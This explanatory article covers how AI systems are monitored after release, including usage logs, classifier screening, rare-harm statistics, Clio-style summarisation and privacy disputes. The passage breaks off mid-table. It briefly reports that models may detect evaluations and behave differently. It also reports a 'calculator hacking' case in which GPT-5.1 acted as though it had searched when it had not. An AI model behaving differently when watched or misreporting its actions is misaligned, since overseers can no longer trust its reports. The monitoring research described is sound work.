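# Monitoring AI systems after release: usage logs, refusals, complaints, incident reports and harms that appear only at scale

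## What is watched after release, and why testing beforehand misses some harms

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after people have begun to use it. It draws on records that the running system keeps automatically, complaints from users, reports that companies file with authorities, and surveys and trials among the people the system affects. Companies also test their systems before release, usually with prepared questions or with teams that try to provoke bad behaviour, but these tests have known limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may respond differently to the same input at different times, that controlled tests leave out most of the situations real users create, and that some models can detect an evaluation and so may behave differently in ordinary use. *The California Report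 on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so somebody has to record the harms that occur.

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and offers it to others, and a deployer uses a provider's system in its own product or work. For example, OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4, and the language-teaching company Duolingo became a deployer when it built GPT-4 into Duolingo Max. Telemetry is the data that a running system records about its use, such as requests, answers, errors and ratings. It includes the output of classifiers, which are programs (often language models) that label content, for instance as a possible threat of violence. It also includes refusals, which occur when the model or a separate filter declines a request. An incident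 is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure led to harm, and a near miss is one that could have led to harm but did not. An adverse event, a broader term from medicine, is harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A signal is a pattern in reports or data that may indicate a new harm and calls for investigation.

### Three streams of information

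*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides post-release information into three types. Model integration and usage information covers which companies build products on a model, in which industries and regions, and how many requests the model processes. The host (the company whose servers run the model) usually has this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product. Application developers hold most of it, as logs, user feedback and field tests. Incident and impact information covers harms, near misses and slower effects, such as those on employment or income. Outsiders have to gather much of this from incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics.

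How much a company can see of an AI system's use depends on its role in supplying the system. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it receives nearly everything that passes through the product. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, runs on Microsoft's Azure servers and reaches the public through other firms' applications. Microsoft processes the data there, but its customers expect confidentiality, and Mistral may depend on other companies to learn how people use its model. Open-weight models may have no central record of use, because anyone can download the files and run the model on their own hardware.

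Even the most complete log records only what happens inside the product. It may contain medical advice but not show whether the user followed it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations without exposing individual users, that chat data do not reveal the full effects on society or show definitively what a user intended.

For this reason, Stein and colleagues want governments to link these streams of data. Their list of data worth requesting includes the number of users, the total volume of requests, the sectors in which people use a model, anonymised chat logs from consenting users, and the number of declined requests and closed accounts. They warn that requiring a company to publish the last two figures, which reflect how much misuse it detects, gives it a reason to detect less. They argue largely by analogy with drug regulation,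 transport accident boards and hospital incident reporting, which they judge at least partly effective. They say that civil society groups with limited capacity do most of the monitoring of AI itself.

### What NIST AI 800-4 covers

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, gives the most systematic account of what such monitoring might include. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring.

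| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers; gradual decline in performance is hard to detect; long-term tracking is costly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines; indirect costs escape the accounts |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Little research on how people and systems influence each other; little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
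| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by the system is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations; a complex and changing body of rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss diffuse harm; effects of open-weight models are hard to follow |

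Participants raised some complaints in all six categories. They lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, did not know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and saw few incentives for companies to report incidents. They also repeatedly mentioned cost and a shortage of qualified staff. The report records expert opinion and does not measure how common each gap is in practice. Its scope is also too narrow for its sixth category, large-scale impacts. It covers only the measurement of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out societal indicators and economic trends, where one would expect many of those impacts to show.

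### Harms that appear only at scale

Even careful testing can miss four kinds of harm, each for a different reason: rare events, effects that build up in one person over months, small shifts spread over many people, and the same error repeated everywhere at once.

Testing before release can miss rare failures because testers can run only a limited number of conversations. Suppose they run *n* conversations and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations with no failures, the upper 95% bound is therefore 3 in 100,000, and at that rate a billion conversations would produce about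 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but to lower the bound to one in a billion, testers would need 3 billion conversations with no failures. The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that the person or program checking them catches every failure.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used by OpenAI researchers, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real past conversations. The researchers acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

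Examining more conversations does little to reveal harms that build up in one person, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, because each conversation may look harmless by itself. The unit of observation has to be the person. A heavy user who holds ten conversations a day for six months has about 1,800 in all, so 100,000 conversations cover the histories of only 55 such people. Even if none of those histories shows harm, the true rate could still be roughly 5 people in 100. Few tests follow anyone for that long. The simulation by Williams and colleagues regenerates a single reply. Their preliminary trials with several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but they tracked only misbehaviours that a grading program can identify from the final reply.

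A small shift spread over many people is hard to see because the events in question already happen. Suppose 1.0% of conversations contain a certain kind of bad advice, and a new model raises the share to 1.1%. Over a billion conversations the difference is a million extra cases, yet no single case looks new. To detect the rise, an analyst compares a group of conversations from before with a group from after. A common shortcut for the necessary size of each group is

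*n* = 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²,

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *δ* the difference between them. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up; 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p* = 0.0105 and *δ* = 0.001 the formula gives about 166,000 conversations in each group (the fuller formula, without the rounding, gives 163,000). With 10,000 in each group the chance of detection falls to about one in ten. If many conversations come from the same users, the necessary number rises further, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

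A large provider has enough conversations in its logs to detect a rise of a tenth in misbehaviour, but it is hard to tell what caused the rise. Williams and colleagues compared misbehaviour rates over the service lives of several OpenAI models and found that the median variation within one model's deployment exceeded the median change from one model to the next. They note that updates to the standing instructions OpenAI gives its models confound the comparison, but variation this large could easily hide a rise of a tenth.

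When many organisations use the same AI system, its errors can do more harm without raising the average error rate. Stein and colleagues give the example of a few AI systems screening CVs for many companies, which could make an applicant who faces discrimination from one employer more likely to face it from others. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten use one system that makes the same mistake about the same CV every time, the chance is 10%. In both cases, each employer would find a 10% error rate in its own records. Only information about which employers use which model, the first of the streams above, would reveal the difference.

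### Forecasts from small tests

If testers cannot count rare events directly, they may still be able to extrapolate to them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model's answers are partly random, so a query the model usually refuses may occasionally produce dangerous instructions. For each test query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour in question. This estimate is informative even when every answer in the test was harmless.

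The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level such that one query in *n* has an elicitation probability at or above it. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000), but a deployment of 100,000 queries requires an estimate of *Q*(100,000). Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate *Q*(100,000).

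Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The one-in-10,000 query would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the one-in-100,000 query about once in 60. Also, if a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

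Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is an improvement, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release. The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both used queries from the same source.

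Forecasts were less accurate in a later test on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They suggest that the highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or that the test may lack a rare kind of input that deployment contains. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict those hundred failures. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst scores fall closer to the line, which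 cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings.

The method also needs somebody to name the harm in advance. Before Jones and colleagues could compute an elicitation probability, they had to define the output they were looking for as a particular sentence, a keyword or the misaligned option in a multiple-choice question. Newer techniques can estimate the probability of rarer events, but they have the same requirement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harmful-output probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harm is common, and then correcting for the distortion. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by multiplying conditional probabilities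 along a chain of progressively more severe events. Their test cases were excessively long and repetitive answers, both easy to define. They also warn that their probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Naming the harm is often the hard part. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, because what a system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and surrounding software.

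The simulation by Williams and colleagues partly avoids the requirement, because an automated audit searches the simulated replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour. In a retrospective run, the audit would have found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues forecast that the same behaviour would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In a billion conversations, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. They attribute most of the error to mismatches between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can perhaps fix. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the simulation did not significantly outperform the assumption that each rate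 would stay the same as under the previous model, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by half or more.

### Counts, exposure and reporting

After release nobody has to forecast whether a harm will occur, and it may seem enough to count the incidents. The count, however, is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × probability that someone reports the harm.

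Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, and it is the denominator of a harm rate. Prevalence also requires a denominator, because it is the share of users or conversations that show a given feature in a given period.

The number of harm reports alone does not show which of two chatbots causes harm more often, because the chatbots may differ in how much they are used and in what share of harms their users report. In an invented example, chatbot A has 300 reports from a billion conversations, and chatbot B has 60 from 50 million. A has more reports, but B has more per million conversations, 1.2 compared with 0.3. If A's users report one harm in a hundred, while B serves hospitals whose staff report one in ten, the underlying rates are 30 harms per million conversations for A and 12 for B. Reports of harms that the chatbot did not cause distort the comparison further.

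How likely people are to report a problem is rarely known and probably varies a great deal. Participants in the NIST workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research that found people stay silent when reporting is too burdensome or when they do not know they can report. Reports may therefore rise because of a newspaper story, a more visible complaint button or growth in the number of users, even if the system has not changed. Drug regulators, whose reporting schemes have the same weakness, treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate and do not use it to estimate the rate of harm.

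Some harms generate almost no reports, however many people they affect. A person who receives slightly worse advice than before, or whom ten employers reject for the same hidden reason, has no event to report. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues ask how an incident log could capture a harm that affects thousands of people but may be unobservable in any one of them. For harms that people do report, working out how common they are requires a measure of total use. Hosts and providers know how many requests their models process, and Stein and colleagues list total request volume and the size of the user base first among the figures for governments to request.

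## How usage logs are collected, screened and summarised

### From request to stored record

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to appeal a tax bill. The app sends the question to the provider's servers with the earlier turns of the conversation and the provider's standing instructions to the model. The server typically records the account, the time and the model version. Classifiers may score the question before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it. The log then contains the answer or refusal, along with any classifier scores, errors and user rating. The version of the standing instructions is also worth storing, because updates to them confounded Williams and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI's models.

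Retention periods for usage logs vary by provider, product and user settings. Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended retention to five years for users who do not opt out of letting it train on their chats. Some organisations have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no lasting copy of their requests and answers. Short retention protects users but limits what an investigator can find later. If researchers suspect after a year that a chatbot has been making people dependent on it, they need the early conversations, which a company that deletes its logs every month no longer has.

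Only a small number of Anthropic's employees can read stored conversations, and only for limited purposes such as enforcing its usage policy or auditing its safety systems, according to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*. Employees who study broad usage patterns have no access to raw conversations for that work, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?* reported in October 2026 that companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can also get AI-written reports on a sample of a team's conversations. Anthropic says these reports are not for judging individual performance.

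Logging is harder when the system is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to open files or run programs. When a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the model requests a file, software on the user's computer returns its contents, the model requests an edit, and the cycle may repeat dozens of times. Each call needs its own record of the tool, the instruction, the result and any error, and the records need a common identifier so that an investigator can put them back in order. A classifier that reads only the final answer will miss the error if the agent deletes the wrong folder at step 17 but ends by reporting that the test now passes.

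The provider also sees only the text that passes through the model, which includes the agent's command and the tool's response but may not show what the command did to the computer. Other records may be held by the company that runs the tool or on the user's own machine, which is one reason Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the main difficulties. The figures that customers receive about agents often serve purposes other than detecting harm. According to SD Times' *Anthropic’s Claude Code gets new analytics dashboard*, the dashboard that Anthropic added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025 tracked lines of code accepted, the acceptance rate of suggestions, user activity and spending. A destructive command could leave all of these unchanged. The newer workplace reports include failed tool calls, but present them as obstacles to productivity.

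### Screening in layers

People cannot read millions of conversations a day, and even automated reading costs money. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, could summarise 100,000 conversations of average length for $45. At the prices they give, the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $540. For a billion conversations, those figures become $450,000 and $5.4 million. A provider can save most of the difference by screening in layers, with a cheap classifier scoring all traffic, a more expensive model rereading what the classifier flags, and people examining what is left.

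Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Neither is the number a reviewer cares about most, which is precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful. Precision also depends on prevalence:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

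If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, most of the conversations flagged by a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity will be harmless. Among a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,095 flagged conversations are therefore harmful. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1.

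A second model can remove many of the first model's false flags, but how many depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. The invented figures below illustrate this. They assume that the second model recognises 90% of the harmful conversations it receives, whether or not it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Flags per million conversations | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
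| After the first classifier | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| After a second model that clears 95% of the false flags | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| After a second model that clears 60% of the false flags | 86 | 400 | 18% |

The less favourable case is realistic, because the only harmless conversations the second model sees are those that looked harmful to the first. The second model also discards some real cases, and later steps cannot recover those the first classifier missed, so it makes sense to set the first classifier's threshold low and accept more false flags. With sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, the first classifier would pass on 99 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, and the more expensive second model would still read only about 1% of the traffic.

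A safety classifier's errors cluster by topic. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and had a Claude model rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers often wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and advice on CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations grouped as requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those grouped as unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

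Those two percentages would equal the classifiers' sensitivity only if every conversation in the group broke the rules. The comparison also treats the Claude ratings as correct. Those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings in a check on 200 conversations, which is good but leaves room for errors that both programs share. Still, the pattern means one overall specificity figure can be misleading, because a keen Dungeons & Dragons player may trigger flags every week while most users never trigger one.

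### Correcting a prevalence estimate

The share of conversations that a classifier flags is not the prevalence of the harm. In the example above, the classifier flags about 1,095 conversations per million, although only 100 are harmful. If the error rates are known, one can work backwards. Let *f* be the share flagged, *Se* the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *P* the true prevalence. The flags consist of correct ones and false ones, so

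*f* = *Se* × *P* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *P*),

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With *f* = 0.001095, *Se* = 0.95 and *Sp* = 0.999, the formula gives the correct prevalence, 1 in 10,000. If the true specificity is 99.89%, however, the expected number of false flags is 1,100 per million, more than the total observed, and the corrected estimate falls slightly below zero, which an analyst would report as zero. If the true specificity is 99.91%, the estimate doubles to about 2 in 10,000. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in specificity can therefore determine whether the analyst finds any harm at all. The same error hardly matters for a common harm. At a prevalence of 1%, using 99.89% instead of 99.9% changes the estimate from 1.00% to 0.99%.

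Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of labelling. To know a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 384,000 harmless conversations. Reading a random sample of flagged conversations takes much less work, and the resulting estimate doesn't depend on specificity. If 87 of 1,000 sampled flags are correct, the precision is 8.7%, give or take about 1.7 points. Multiplying the precision by the flag rate gives 95 correctly flagged conversations per million, with a margin of roughly 20.

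Dividing by sensitivity then gives the prevalence, but sensitivity is hard to measure because missed cases are so rare among unflagged conversations. The five missed cases lie among some 999,000 unflagged conversations, about one in 200,000, so a random sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of containing one. Reviewers can find more of them by sampling most heavily just below the classifier's threshold. This helps with near misses but does little to find harmful conversations that the classifier scores far below the threshold. If true sensitivity is 50% rather than 95%, the real prevalence is almost twice the estimate. All of this assumes that reviewers are allowed to read the conversations and that they judge them correctly.

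### How Clio summarises conversations

A classifier finds only what somebody has trained or instructed it to find. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, instead starts from the conversations and looks for patterns in them. Tamkin and colleagues describe its steps as follows.

1. **Extracting facets.** For each conversation in a random sample, Clio records several attributes, or facets. Simple code can count the turns. A small language model answers questions such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
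2. **Embedding.** Another model converts each short answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called *k*-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
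4. **Naming clusters.** A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private information.
5. **Building a hierarchy.** A combination of *k*-means and further prompts gathers thousands of clusters under broader headings.
6. **Checking privacy.** A model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that might identify a person or a small group.

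For example, one user in the public WildChat collection asked, in broken English, how to reduce the use of graphics chips when adapting a language model. Clio reduced this to a one-sentence request for technical guidance and placed it in a cluster about developing large language models. An analyst sees the numbers and the headings, which in this case put the cluster under machine-learning methods, within a very broad category for explaining concepts and solving problems.

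The numbers depend on how Anthropic draws the sample. Some runs sample conversations, giving each the same weight. Others sample individual answers and then keep one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. A problem that arises mainly after many turns would look more common in the second kind of run, even if users behaved identically.

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to generate 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and at least 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it scored 84%. Clio had the list of correct top-level topics, so these scores measure how well it sorts conversations more than how well it discovers topics. The artificial conversations may also be tidier than real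 ones, but checks on real data partly address this concern. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. The most common fault was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there, though many of these misplacements were subtle.

The wording of a question can distort the results more than these errors do. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a facet asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow an answer such as "none", Claude will supply one every time. The resulting clusters overstate how common and how serious problems are. Descriptions also tend to reflect the worst interpretation, partly because Clio's prompt favours clear descriptions of harmful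 behaviour. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer or first filtering the conversations with a separate classifier, though the classifier brings back the precision problem.

These faults appeared when Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw cluster descriptions and counts but no chats. They could test their questions on WildChat, where the text is public, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic withheld one of Oxford's facets because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the results.

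Clio also has a safety mode, in which Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. One such run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they amounted to coordinated abuse. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio to look for misuse that its testers had not foreseen. Tamkin and colleagues say that clusters alone never trigger automatic penalties, so a person has to review the accounts first.

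### Versions with a formal privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy protection relies on language models following instructions, and the evidence that it works comes from tests. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts contained private information. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the checking model found none in the final cluster descriptions. The checking model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. These results cannot rule out a leak in another sample or after a change of model.

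Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google researchers that offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take any two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that differ by a single conversation, and let *M* be the random procedure that produces the summaries. For any possible set of outputs *E*, the guarantee requires

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

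If *ε* and *δ* are small, the published summaries would be almost equally likely with or without your conversation, so they reveal little about it.

Urania provides its privacy guarantee by adding random noise wherever the conversations influence the result. It computes noisy cluster centres and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A language model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. At the strictest setting, the noise in a count is typically about five, while one conversation can change the count by at most one. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions about private details.

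Urania's privacy protections remove detail from the summaries. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chats. Urania recovered 72% of the topics in the copy's summaries at its loosest setting and 8% at its strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this means little because it gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics vanished. The size threshold is most likely to remove small clusters, and a new harm is likely to begin as one.

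Even the strict setting gives a weak formal guarantee. Its *ε* totals 5 across the separate steps, including the choice of keywords, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to *e*⁵, or about 148. At the loosest setting, the total is 17 and the factor is about 24 million. These are worst-case bounds, and actual leakage may be far lower. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so the worst-case *ε* for a person with ten conversations in the data is ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

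Google has since applied the approach to prompts for creating and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) says the approach has the advantage of not depending on a model to remove private data perfectly. The paper also claims that the summaries will not contain such data, but differential privacy guarantees only a limit on the influence of any single conversation. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a later method with formal guarantees, notes that earlier private methods mostly publish counts for one attribute at a time. An analyst could learn how many conversations concern medicine and how many are in Spanish, but not how many of the Spanish conversations concern medicine.

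### The privacy dispute

Critics object that summaries of usage logs may expose what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' plans. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted on a local copy of Clio. They conclude that protections that rely on language models are inadequate without a formal guarantee. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It considers this kind of attack possible in principle but far too difficult in practice to be worth the effort.

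Anthropic also arranged an outside audit, in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the clusters in the three studies. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. The failure of one determined attempt on real published data is compatible with their experiment, which shows that Clio's protections can fail under conditions that favour the attacker. Neither result gives the probability of a leak from the live system.

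A broader objection is that users may dislike having a company's software classify their intimate conversations, even if no summary names them. An employer or a government could also later use records kept for safety. Tamkin and colleagues consulted civil liberties experts, who raised government access in particular. Differential privacy does not answer this objection because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it protects the published summaries but does not reduce the risks of collecting data centrally.

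Tamkin and colleagues reply that the alternative is not knowing how people use and misuse a widely available technology, and that automated summaries intrude less than human reviewers would. They add that Clio does not support analysis by location and that publishing its design lets outsiders criticise it. This is a good argument for aggregate research, but a weaker one for the safety runs, which are meant to find particular accounts. In those runs, users depend on rules about who may look at their data, why they may look and how long the company keeps it, and outsiders have few ways to check that staff follow these rules.

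### What the logs leave out

Stricter privacy rules also make some harms harder to find. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. This makes users less likely to be identified, but removes more of the small clusters in which an unusual harm might appear. Tamkin and colleagues already warn that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent.

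Much traffic never enters the analysis. The published Clio results cover individual users and exclude business customers. The safety runs include some traffic from developers who build on Claude, but none from organisations with zero-retention agreements. Organisations with sensitive data have the most reason to ask for such agreements, so the missing conversations probably differ from the rest. Conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own machines are also missing.

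Logs also record activity by account rather than by person. Someone who splits a harmful project among three companies' chatbots may leave only innocent-looking fragments with each company. Using several chatbots can also hide a growing dependence, because no company sees the total hours the person spends talking to them. Even within one company, research runs of Clio do not follow people over time. Each study draws a new random sample, which Anthropic counts as a privacy protection, so these runs cannot detect harms that build up slowly and take months of observation to identify.

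Finally, a log can mislead about harm that happens after the chat. Someone who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may have thanked it during the chat, and only that user, or somebody who knows them, can connect the advice to the injury. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes all chats from the reports that people submit because they believe something went wrong.

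## What studies of usage logs have found

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that with roughly 800 million weekly users, this means about 1.2 million people with signs of possible suicidal planning, 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional dependence. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

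To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of distress, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. It warns that small differences in method can considerably change figures for such rare events, and that it accepts some false flags to miss fewer real cases. It does not say how many of the flags are false. If 0.15% is the share of users the system flags, and the system wrongly flags one user in 1,000, then two thirds of the flags are false and only about 400,000 of the 1.2 million people were flagged correctly.

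OpenAI's weekly figure of 1.2 million ChatGPT users showing signs of suicidal planning does not give the total for a year. That total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week, and OpenAI does not say where in that range it falls. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in any large population have suicidal thoughts and some of them will mention these to a chatbot. Finding out whether chatbots make things worse requires comparing users with similar people who use them less or not at all, which trials and health records sometimes make possible.

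The definition of distress affects the count at least as much as the choice of users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users or their relatives donated the histories, and all 19 contained signs of delusional thinking. Among 391,562 messages, Moore and colleagues confirmed only 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or about 0.035% of user messages if users wrote half the messages. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT as a whole is higher, at 0.05% of messages. Ordinary users are unlikely to write about suicide more often than these 19 people did, so the difference is probably because OpenAI counts implicit signs as well as explicit ones, while Moore and colleagues counted only explicit statements, set a high threshold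 for flagging and read every flagged message themselves.

### How chatbots replied

OpenAI published its estimates together with evidence that an updated version of GPT-5 handled these conversations better. The evidence came from live traffic, clinicians who compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o, and an automated test on difficult conversations.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Test replies that met OpenAI's standard, previous and updated GPT-5 |
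|---|---|---|---|
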